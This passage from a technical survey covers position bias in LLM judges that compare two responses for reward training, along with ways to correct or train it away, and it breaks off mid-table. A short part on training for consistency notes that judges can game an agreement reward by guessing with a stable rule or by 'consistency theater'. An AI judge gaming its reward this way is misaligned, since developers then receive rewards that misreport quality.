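The option to answer "Equal" worked better as part of a longer procedure. The judge first assessed each summary separately, without naming a winner. It then compared the two summaries on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and could answer "Equal" on each. Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower in all eight settings than when the judge compared the summaries on the same four criteria without the separate assessments or the "Equal" option.

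Much of the remaining agreement came from judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did on 51% to 67% of comparisons. A judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless as a source of reward. The judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it reversed its verdict 42% to 51% of the time.

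The "Equal" verdicts did contain some information. In the simpler test, pairs that a judge called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where it named a winner both times. How often a judge answers "Equal" also depends on its settings. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120b's share of "Equal" verdicts fell from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 2.3% at high effort.

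### Possible causes

One proposed cause of position bias is causal attention, which in most language models lets each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The judge can therefore use the response in slot A when processing the one in slot B, but not the other way round. Xinyi Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that causal attention favours earlier positions.

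DeepSeek-V3.1 switched to slot B when the article moved to the end. A preference for the slot next to the article fits the results better than a general pull toward earlier text, which would favour slot A in every prompt. Zarei and colleagues did not test what produces this preference.

The direction of the bias can also differ between models that read the same prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had judges rate one text at a time by choosing from a list of five scores with descriptions. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place, so an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time. Both models use causal attention, so other differences, perhaps in their training, must affect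 the direction.

Another possible cause is that the judge tends to produce the letter A regardless of which response it stands for. Most tests can't separate this label preference from a preference for the first slot, because they always label the first response A. Showing the response labelled B first would separate the two.

A label preference can't be the only cause of position bias. Zarei and colleagues called the first summary A in both of their layouts, so a fixed preference for one letter can't explain why the favoured position changed. In the experiment with rotated scores, the rotation would have cancelled out a preference for a particular score, but a preference for a particular position remained.

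Position bias also appears in models that don't produce a verdict token. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that return a single number. They moved the correct answer within a list of options and found deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. Removing an estimated direction for position from each model's internal state reduced the bias in three of the five, so those three represented position at least partly in a simple form. No one has tested whether this is also true of generative judges that compare two responses.

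Finally, if a judge that reasons in writing begins by praising the first response, the rest of its analysis may support that opinion. This could make order matter more, but position bias also occurs without written reasoning. In Zarei and colleagues' basic test, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 returned only a verdict and a strength of preference, and they still flipped on 28% to 53% of pairs.

In a further test, the judge assessed each summary without seeing the other, and the researchers reused the same assessments in both presentation orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, adding these assessments clearly reduced flips in three of eight settings. In the other five, the change was too small to distinguish from the effects of prompt wording. Even with identical assessments, the judges flipped on 27% to 63% of comparisons, so much of the bias arose when they compared the summaries.

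## Correcting for order when responses are scored

A developer can cancel a judge's preference for one position by showing it every pair in both orders and combining the two results. Some ways of combining them also weaken the judge's preference for the better response, mostly when the two responses are close in quality.

### The additive model

In the simple model of position bias, the judge adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever response is in slot A, and a negative b favours slot B. If d is the rollout's log-odds against the anchor without this bias, the judge prefers the rollout with probability

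sigmoid(d + b) with the rollout in slot A

sigmoid(d − b) with the rollout in slot B

Averaging the two log-odds gives [(d + b) + (d − b)] / 2 = d, so the bias b cancels exactly. Half their difference is b.

Averaging the two probabilities underestimates the preference. Suppose the judge's unbiased log-odds for the rollout are d = 2 and its bias toward slot A is b = 2. The rollout then wins with probability sigmoid(4) = 0.982 in slot A and sigmoid(0) = 0.500 in slot B. The average is 0.741, but an unbiased judge would give sigmoid(2) = 0.881. The sigmoid is nearly flat close to 1, so the bias adds only 0.10 to the probability in slot A but subtracts 0.38 in slot B. The log-odds of 0.741 are 1.05, about half the true value.

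A bias of 2 is large but realistic. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted b for 15 judges that compared factual answers in both orders. The estimates ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 1.36, which would give slot A about 80% of the wins between equally good answers, but it comes from a single set of 30 answers.

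Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, derived how far averaging pulls a probability towards 0.5. With u = tanh(d/2) and t = tanh(b/2),

average − 1/2 = (sigmoid(d) − 1/2) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

The fraction is positive and, unless b or d is zero, less than 1, so the average stays on the correct side of 0.5. The average also rises with d, so a judge with constant b still ranks rollouts correctly against the same anchor, though the distances between their scores change. Near d = 0, the average's log-odds shrink to 1 − t² times their true value, which is 42% when b = 2. For a clear winner, they fall by a nearly fixed amount, about 1.3 when b = 2.

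Because of this uneven shrinkage, the averaged probabilities no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. For three responses with scores of 3, 1.5 and 0, and a judge with b = 2, they imply a gap of 0.73 between the first and second responses and the same gap between the second and third. Under the model, the gap between the first and third should be the sum of these, 1.46, but the averaged probabilities imply 1.83, so no set of scores can produce all three gaps.

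In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the predicted shrinkage on real judges. Their measure D, which is the same as t, is the probability that a judge picks slot A minus the probability that it picks slot B when the responses are equally good. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, D is 0.8, and a model that ignores position should recover only 36% of the judge's sensitivity to quality, even when the orders are balanced. They estimated each judge's position effect on 594 prompts, then measured its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without a correction for position. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99. The test left out three judges for which the comparison was impossible. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments, so a correction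 could recover almost nothing.

Log-odds averaging is exact under the model, but it relies on the judge's extreme probabilities being meaningful. They often aren't when the judge writes an analysis first, because the verdict token then mostly repeats the analysis. Suppose the rollout gets a probability of 0.9999 in one order and 0.01 in the other. The judge has favored each response once, and the probabilities average 0.505. But the log-odds, 9.2 and −4.6, average 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91, so the rollout wins easily because one verdict was slightly closer to certainty than the other. Averaging the probabilities is safer for such judges, ideally over several analyses in each order.

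### Costs of each remedy

The table assumes that b is constant.

| Remedy | Calls per pair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Rewards depend on the order drawn; their average is too close to 0.5 |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 2 | No error, if the probabilities are reliable |
| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 2 | Correct winner, but differences shrink |
| Both orders, disagreements count as ties | 2 | No signal from a deterministic judge when d is closer to zero than b |
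| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 2 | No reward for those same pairs |
| b estimated once and subtracted | 1, plus calibration | Any error in the estimate |

Random order takes no extra compute, but works best when there are many comparisons to average. With d = 2 and b = 2, two equally good rollouts could receive scores of 0.982 and 0.500 just because they were shown in different orders. This noise averages out on a leaderboard that pools thousands of comparisons, but not within a group of four rollouts.

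Counting disagreements between the two orders as ties is common when the judge returns only a letter. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) used this rule to compare student essays. If an essay won in both orders, it scored 1 and the other scored 0. Otherwise, both scored 0.5, even when only one of the two verdicts was a tie.

If the judge is deterministic, the same slot wins both times whenever d is closer to zero than b, and the rollout gets 0.5. The next table shows how a judge with b = 2 scores four rollouts against one anchor.

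| True log-odds d | Unbiased probability, recovered by averaging log-odds | Average of probabilities | Average of deterministic verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.553 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.674 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.806 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.907 | 1 |

The verdicts favour neither slot on average, but they no longer distinguish the first rollout from the second. A rollout with d = −1.5 would also get 0.5, although the judge rates it below the anchor. Random variation in the verdicts preserves some of this information because, over many samples in both orders, the share of votes approaches the average of the probabilities.

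In Shibata and Miyamura's study, Mistral-7B was inconsistent on 51.4% of pairs, so the tie rule discarded about half of its preferences. The scores were still useful because the researchers sampled 5,000 pairs and trained a small model to predict essay scores from the results. On one of two essay collections, the scores' agreement with human graders was 0.617 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.429 when Mistral-7B graded essays directly. A rollout compared with only one anchor has no other comparisons to make up for a tie.

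*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a noisier version of this rule. When the two orders disagree, it picks the winner at random. Each response still gets 0.5 on average, but any single comparison gives it 0 or 1. This ensures that a tournament always has a winner, but adds random error in close contests.

Discarding disagreements makes more sense when a pair has several verdicts. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge compares two pieces of code on many separate criteria, and the software drops only the criteria whose verdict changes when the order is swapped. Before filtering, 44.4% of the verdicts favoured slot A and 31.5% favoured slot B; afterwards, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The paper reports that about 34% of verdicts were discarded, although its totals of 75,177 before filtering and 55,511 after imply 26%. The balanced shares show that the preference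 for slot A has gone, but the remaining verdicts may still be wrong.

If the judge gives only one overall verdict, discarding it leaves the rollout without a reward. The remaining comparisons are also mostly easy ones, because the discarded pairs differ little in quality.

### Estimating the bias once

If b is the same for every pair, a developer can estimate it from a calibration set and then show each new pair in only one order. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) multiplies the odds in favour of slot A by a constant, chosen so that each slot wins half the time. Under the additive model, the right multiplier is e^(−b), which subtracts b from the log-odds.

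Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, estimate b from the mean probability that slot A wins. If the mean is 0.7, they subtract its log-odds, 0.85, from each comparison. They derive this as an approximation, and it underestimates b when responses differ in quality, through the same shrinkage that affects two-order averages. For example, if d is 2 for half the pairs and −2 for the rest, a judge with b = 2 gives slot A a mean probability of 0.741, so the estimate is only 1.05.

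Both methods assume that the responses in slot A are no better on average than those in slot B. Random assignment ensures this. But if rollouts always go in slot A and are usually better than the anchor, the correction subtracts their real advantage along with the position bias.

*DIAL* instead estimates b together with a score for each item. For item i against item j, its model is

log-odds that i wins = s_i − s_j + b if i comes first, or s_i − s_j − b if i comes second

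The data can separate b from the scores even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose x comes first against y, y first against z, and z first against x. Adding the log-odds that the first response wins gives

(s_x − s_y + b) + (s_y − s_z + b) + (s_z − s_x + b) = 3b

Adding up the comparisons around a closed loop cancels the scores and leaves only the bias, b. Cai and colleagues prove that, provided the comparisons link all the items, b is identifiable exactly when some closed loop has order effects that don't cancel. The shortest such loop is a pair shown in both orders.

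Comparing every rollout with one anchor creates no loops, so the position bias b can't be separated from the scores if each pair is judged only once. For example, if the rollouts are always first, a judge with b = 1 and an anchor that scores 0 produces the same probabilities as an unbiased judge and an anchor that scores −1. Adding rollouts or putting some of them second doesn't help. Judging even one pair in both orders makes b identifiable in principle, but a reliable estimate needs more such pairs. Comparing rollouts with each other could also make b identifiable by creating a loop, but then a judge that really prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would seem to have a position bias.

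Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three human-preference benchmarks, with every comparison shown in both orders. For the five judges most sensitive to order, they then kept all judgments in one order but only 5% in the other. This made a pooled model that ignored order much worse at predicting held-out human preferences, while *DIAL*'s predictions remained stable. *DIAL*'s predictions also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time. The items in these tests were language models, each with one score across many prompts, so the results don't show how well the method would score individual rollouts.

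In a simulation with known biases, *DIAL* estimated b with a typical error of 0.039 from 20,000 judgments, compared with 0.68 for assuming that b was zero.

### More than two options

A judge could also choose the best of several rollouts in one prompt. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends log-odds averaging to this case. The software it describes, AnyJev, reads a language model's choice from the probabilities of the option labels, with no written reasoning.

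With K options, the method rotates the list K times. Three options appear as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so each occupies every position once. Suppose the logit for option i in position j is c_i + b_j, where c_i depends on the option and b_j on the position. In rotation t, the log-probability of option i is

log q_t(i) = c_i + b_j(t,i) − log Z_t

where j(t,i) is the option's position in that rotation and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging over the K rotations gives every option c_i plus the same constant, because each option has received every position's bias exactly once. A constant added to every option has no effect once the software converts the averages back into probabilities, so the result depends only on the c values. Averaging the probabilities themselves would not have this property.

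Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 11 models on classification tasks that each had 20 options. They measured how often reversing the list of options changed a model's answer.

| Task | Answers changed, one order | Answers changed, rotations averaged | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotations averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking queries | 32.8% | 13.8% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | 33.4% | 18.3% | 60.9% | 66.8% |

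Under the additive model, no answers should have changed after averaging, but some did, so the model is only approximate. Rotating the list leaves most neighbouring options next to each other, while reversing it changes which neighbour comes first. The effect of an option's position may therefore depend on the options around it.

In a two-option task, the rotations are the two orders. Averaging over them reduced the share of changed answers from 18.0% to zero. It had to, because the average contains the same two results whichever order comes first, so the drop doesn't support the model. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.0% to 73.3%.

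Using every rotation of K options requires K passes over the prompt. On an 18-option question, a rule that stopped once one option was far enough ahead used 7.3 rotations on average. It gave the same answer as using all 18 on 98.7% of decisions and handled 2.2 times as many decisions per second.

AnyJev can also correct for labels that the model chooses too often, using their average probabilities on earlier inputs. This is the many-option version of estimating b once. Adding it to the rotations raised accuracy on banking queries from 73.7% to 75.2%, but on a separate benchmark of 46,320 decisions it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the correction does harm when the correct answers are spread very unevenly across labels.

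### When the bias varies

Showing one pair in both orders can't test the additive model, because some values of d and b will always fit the two probabilities. Testing the model requires comparing the bias b across different pairs, prompts or tasks.

In one such comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a b of only 0.05 on the factual answers used by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, but *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position effect of −2.35 on summaries, a strong preference for slot B. The scales may differ, but the counts also show a strong preference for slot B. Of 908 order-sensitive results, slot B won in both orders in 794 and slot A did so in one. The studies differed in more than their tasks, so the change could come from the prompt or from the texts. In Zarei and colleagues' experiments, moving the article reversed the favoured slot, which shows that the prompt alone can have this effect. Either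 way, an estimate of b from one setup may not apply to another.

The bias can also vary within a task, with some flips favouring slot A and others slot B. In *BayesJudge*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose slot B in both orders in 68 cases and slot A in both orders in 38, though random variation could explain some of these. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), being first raised a response's score by about half a point on a 10-point scale, but only 69% to 78% of comparisons leaned towards the first response.

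*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that judges' preference for one slot varied by criterion and language. On a measure where zero means no preference for either slot, judges averaged +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness, and +0.21 for English and +0.11 for Urdu. These results suggest that b depends on content, but don't prove it, because the same b has less effect on verdicts when the responses differ more in quality.

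Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. In that case b would shrink as the quality gap grows, and a constant correction would be too large for clear winners. Suppose b is 2 for close pairs but 0.5 for a rollout with d = 3. With the rollout in slot A, subtracting 2 leaves log-odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, instead of the true 0.95. Averaging this pair's log-odds over both orders would still give exactly 3, because the pair's own b cancels.

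Cai and colleagues simulated a bias that varied between pairs while *DIAL* still assumed one constant per judge. As the standard deviation of that variation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between *DIAL*'s scores and the true ones fell from 0.97 to 0.93. This is a small loss for rankings that pool thousands of comparisons, but a single rollout's reward would include the full error in b for its own pair.

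Averaging log-odds over both orders still gives a biased score if the bonus for being in slot A depends on which response is there. If the rollout gains 2 from being first but the anchor gains only 1, the two log-odds are d + 2 and d − 1, where d is the rollout's log-odds without position bias, and their average is d + 0.5. Swapping the pair can't reveal this error, because the probabilities would be the same if the rollout were better by another 0.5 and both responses gained 1.5 from being first.

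Swapping the order of responses also doesn't remove biases that move with the response, such as a preference for elaborate answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. When they used biased judges to pick the five best answers from each set of 30, the judges found 61% of them, with or without a majority vote over both orders. Correcting for length raised this to 85%, but only because the researchers had made length unrelated to quality. Comparisons alone can't show whether a judge prefers longer answers because they are longer or because they are better.

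## Training judges to ignore order

Correcting the scores leaves the judge itself biased, so every new rollout needs a second call or an estimate of the bias. Developers can also train the judge to give the same verdict whichever response comes first. If that works, one call per rollout is enough.

### Shuffled training data

The simplest method is to randomise the order of the responses in the judge's training data, or to include every pair twice, once in each order. If the better response came first in 70% of the examples, the judge could lower its training loss by favouring slot A regardless of content. With an even split, the same habit raises the average loss. For example, a judge that gives the better response log-odds of 1 has a loss (−log p) of 0.31. Adding 1 to slot A's log-odds cuts the loss to 0.13 when the better response comes first but raises it to 0.69 when it comes second,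 for an average of 0.41. Training therefore reduces a slot preference that many pairs share.

Order effects that depend on the particular texts are harder to remove, because correcting one pair may do little for the next. Training also scores each example separately and never compares the two verdicts on a pair. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two responses is better. If it picks slot A in both orders, it is right once and wrong once. If it picks one of the responses and stays with it, it is right twice or not at all. Both habits average 50%, so a reward for correct verdicts doesn't favour consistency. If every verdict names a winner, then

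average accuracy = share of pairs right in both orders + flip rate / 2

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods in *J1*, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. They used chat and maths prompts to make 22,000 pairs of responses, each built so that one response was worse, and used GRPO to train the judge to reason before giving its verdict. The table gives percentages for JudgeBench and for PPE Correctness, which contains about 12,700 pairs of responses to tasks with checkable answers.

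| Training | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flip rate | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| One random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

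Training on both orders instead of one random order left the flip rate on PPE at 37%. It lowered the flip rate on JudgeBench by 5 points, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs.

### J1: a reward for being right twice

For the last row of the table, training kept both orders of a pair in the same batch and gave a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both. A flip earns nothing, but a lucky guess still earns the full reward if the judge picks the same response in both orders. The flip rate on PPE fell by 8 points, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 5 points. Average accuracy fell slightly, so the gain came from agreement between the orders, not better judgment.

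After training, the judge still depended on order. On JudgeBench it was right 52.3% of the time in one order and 64.6% in the other. Before training, the figures were 67.4% and 42.3%, so training reversed which order it did better in.

A larger judge, trained from Llama-3.3-70B on both orders without the stricter reward, chose correctly in both orders on 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 48.6%. It still changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 20.6% of pairs.

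Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge that scores one response at a time, so order can't affect it. It ranked 53.8% of PPE pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. Counting each tie as half right gives 58.5%, about the same as the average accuracy of the pairwise judges.

A consistency reward can also have no effect, depending on how the software normalises it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a bonus of 1 for every correct verdict on a pair if the majority verdict was right in both orders. GRPO normalised the rewards for each order separately, and within one order the bonus doubled every reward, so the advantages stayed the same.

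### EIS-GRPO: one group for both orders

In *J4R*, Xu and colleagues changed the GRPO group instead of the reward. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders of a pair as equivalent versions of one prompt, where the correct letter is A in one version and B in the other.

The judge writes 16 analyses with verdicts for each version of the prompt. Each of the 32 outputs earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus or minus 0.5 for its format. Its advantage is the sum of a local term, which compares it with the 16 outputs for the same order, and a global term, which compares it with all 32. The update then changes each output's probability given the version that produced it.

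Suppose a judge picks slot A 75% of the time, whichever response is there, and formats every output correctly.

| Better response | Verdict | Outputs | Local | Global | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In slot A | A (right) | 12 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| In slot A | B (wrong) | 4 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| In slot B | A (wrong) | 12 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |
| In slot B | B (right) | 4 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |

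When the better response is in slot B, the verdict "A" is wrong but common, so the local term discourages it only mildly. The global term also counts the many correct verdicts from the other order, which makes the penalty almost three times as large. If the judge always picked slot A, every local advantage would be zero, and the judge would learn nothing from the pair under ordinary GRPO. The global advantages would still be +1 when the better response is in slot A and −1 when it is in slot B.

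This penalty is weaker than it looks, because in policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the choice of mean to subtract affects the noise in an update but not its direction when averaged over many samples. When all 16 verdicts in one order are wrong, the global term makes all 16 texts less likely without giving the judge a better one to learn from. The shared group doesn't directly reward agreement, so the evidence for using it is experimental.

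Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to maths and logical-reading questions. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. Each cell shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly in both orders, then the consistency.

| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 / 68.9 | 37.7 / 68.6 |
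| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced | 52.0 / 73.4 | 41.3 / 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7 / 77.7 | 42.0 / 78.0 |
| EIS-GRPO, global term only | 49.1 / 69.4 | 38.0 / 68.6 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 / 81.1 | 45.0 / 80.5 |

EIS-GRPO did best on every measure, but the global term alone brought almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the global term too weakly reinforces rare correct verdicts in the order where the judge does badly. In the example above, such a verdict gets +1.00 from the global term and +1.73 from the local one.

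The method also worked with a weaker starting model. The share of JudgeBench pairs that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged correctly in both orders rose from 38.9% to 52.3%, and its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench rose from 57.8% to 73.6%.

The training data came from tasks with checkable answers, but developers need pairwise judges mostly for tasks without them. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary chat, CompassJudger-7B's score fell, from 83.3% to 77.8% on helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers. Its score on summaries rose from 64.2% to 66.9%. The judge trained from Qwen2.5 improved on all three.

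### PA-GRPO: a shared group and a reward for agreement

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines a shared group with a consistency reward. The judge writes eight verdicts for each order, and the software pairs each verdict with the same-numbered verdict from the other order. A verdict gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Both verdicts in a pair get another +1 if they pick the same response and −1 if they don't. Length and format raise or lower the reward slightly. The "cross-permutation" advantage compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of all 16, without a local term.

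Leaving out length and format, the rewards are:

| Matched verdicts | Reward for the right verdict | Reward for the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | +2 | – |
| One right, one wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Both wrong | – | 0 |

When the judge is wrong in one order, a right verdict in the other order earns no more than a wrong one. Being right in one order therefore increases the reward only if the judge is sometimes right in the other, as with J1's reward. If the agreement reward counted double, a right verdict would earn −1 and a wrong one +1 when the verdict in the other order was wrong. When Zheng and colleagues raised the agreement reward's weight from 0.5 to 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, consistency on MT-Bench rose from 86.4% to 88.6% and accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.5%.

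The training pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Zheng and colleagues kept the pairs on which Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Their baseline was a model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same prompts in both orders, with the two versions treated as unrelated. Each cell again gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly in both orders, then the consistency.

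| Judge | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 22.2 / 25.2 | 65.4 / 80.6 | 71.7 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 6.1 / 34.8 | 28.2 / 56.1 | 32.4 / 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 49.4 / 56.3 | 69.3 / 82.5 | 72.0 / 86.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 16.5 / 45.5 | 34.8 / 62.6 | 45.3 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | MT-Bench | 70.3 / 83.4 | 73.7 / 90.6 | 74.8 / 91.6 |
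| Qwen3-32B | JudgeBench | 29.7 / 62.1 | 45.1 / 74.2 | 43.4 / 75.2 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. The "before" figures for Llama-3.1-8B also overstate the effect of training, because the untrained judge answered without reasoning and the trained one reasoned first. With reasoning, the untrained judge was already 68.2% consistent on MT-Bench.

On the same benchmark, adding only the shared group to GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency from 80.6% to 84.2%, and adding only the agreement reward raised it to 83.1%. The shared group helped without a local term, unlike in J4R. The two studies used different models, data and rewards, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

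Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of a response's position separately from that of its letter label. On JudgeBench, the trained Llama-3.1-8B was 79.0% consistent when they swapped only the letters, but 45.5% consistent when they swapped the responses and each kept its letter. Most of the bias that remained on this benchmark therefore came from position.

### The Writing-Zero judge

Training a judge on balanced data may not remove even its average preference for one slot. To train a judge of creative writing, Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyse and score 1,000 pairs of Chinese texts in both orders. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on the resulting 1,000 analyses. Half of these analyses favoured the first text and half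 the second, but the fine-tuned judge preferred the second.

They then trained it further with GRPO, again on both orders, and its rate of choosing the first slot drifted towards 50%. The rate still varied from batch to batch, so they weighted the advantages of correct verdicts by position:

weight if the better text came first = verdicts for the second slot / half the batch

weight if the better text came second = verdicts for the first slot / half the batch

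If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first slot, correct verdicts for the first slot get a weight of 0.8 and those for the second get 1.2. This weighting visibly reduced the variation between batches. Some of that variation was probably chance, since even an unbiased judge's rate of choosing the first slot would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over 100 independent verdicts. The weights depend only on totals, so flips in opposite directions cancel out and go uncorrected.

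Another part of the procedure may have kept training from correcting order-dependent verdicts. The software discarded any prompt on which the judge's verdicts were all right or all wrong. If the judge always picked slot A for some pair, its verdicts were all right in one order and all wrong in the other, so the software discarded both prompts. By the later stages it was discarding over 95% of prompts, and the researchers stopped early because of the cost.

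The finished judge was right on 57.5% of the pairs in a test of creative and cultural writing, compared with 53.0% for Claude, and on 54.8% in a test of everyday messages, compared with 46.8% for Claude. Jia and colleagues don't report a flip rate.

### Consistent but wrong

When training stops a judge from flipping on a pair, the judge may end up right in both orders or wrong in both. The next table shows which outcome replaced the flips in three experiments. The average accuracy for EIS-GRPO is calculated with the formula above, and the share wrong in both orders is 100% minus the other two shares.

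| Comparison | Flip rate | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B before and after EIS-GRPO, JudgeBench | 31.1 → 18.9 | 49.1 → 56.9 | 19.7 → 24.3 | 64.7 → 66.3 |
| J1 8B without and with the stricter reward, PPE | 36.8 → 28.7 | 39.1 → 43.9 | 24.1 → 27.4 | 58.8 → 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO and with PA-GRPO, JudgeBench | 37.4 → 30.0 | 34.8 → 45.3 | 27.8 → 24.7 | 50.4 → 60.1 |

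In the EIS-GRPO and J1 experiments, more than a third of the pairs whose verdicts stopped changing with order were then judged wrongly in both orders, and average accuracy barely changed. With PA-GRPO, Qwen3-8B became both more consistent and more accurate on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, however, its consistency was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO but its accuracy was 2.4 points lower. For Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench, PA-GRPO raised consistency by one point but lowered the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 1.7 points.

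Rewarding a judge for picking the same response in both orders encourages it to guess by a stable rule, such as choosing the longer response, when it can't tell which is better. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B to compare responses that contain images, and rewarded agreement even when both verdicts were wrong. Their software swaps the responses, along with every mention of them in the judge's analysis, and the judge redoes only its final evaluation and scores. Before this reward, the judge chose slot A about twice as often as slot B; afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often. Because the test reuses the earlier analysis, it can't detect order effects in that analysis. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge could give coherent verdicts that follow the swap but ignore the images, which they call "consistency theater".

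*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without human labels. It labels each pair by combining the judge's current votes with its own earlier labels, so a judge that always chose slot A would reinforce its own bias. In tests, however, the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 50.0% to 56.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 54.3% to 56.9% for Qwen3-8B.

### When the policy changes

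All these results come from fixed sets of pairs. Rollouts change during policy training, and they may resemble the anchor more closely than a correct answer resembles an incorrect one. Since flips are more common among close pairs, benchmarks could underestimate the flip rate during training.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that consistency is an unreliable guide to a judge's quality, because close pairs account for most measured inconsistency but often matter least for recovering a ranking that matches human preferences. The argument applies less well to rewards, since GRPO has to rank rollouts for a single prompt, however close they are.

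Accuracy on fixed pairs can also be a poor guide to a judge's value in training. Raychev and colleagues trained judges on both orders of story pairs, some to reason first and some to answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings, according to a separate 32B judge. Raychev and colleagues used both orders for every comparison and discarded pairs whose verdicts cancelled out, but they didn't measure how the flip rate changed as the policy learned.

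*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that a related property, calibration, lasted through policy training. It checked a judge's probabilities against an answer key on 25,600 responses that the policy produced during training. The calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used ordinary token probabilities, and the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat. A similar check for order would send some rollouts to the judge in both orders throughout training. Jia and colleagues trained a policy with their judge but report the judge's slot preference only for its own training.

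## How the anchor's quality changes the preference probability

Even a judge with no position bias gives the same rollout different rewards against different anchors. A stronger anchor lowers every reward in the group. The anchor also changes how far apart the rewards are, and sometimes which of two rollouts gets the higher reward.

### Saturation

Suppose two rollouts have Bradley-Terry scores of 0 and 0.4, so the second is slightly better.

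| Anchor's score | Reward of the rollout at 0 | Reward of the rollout at 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.099 |
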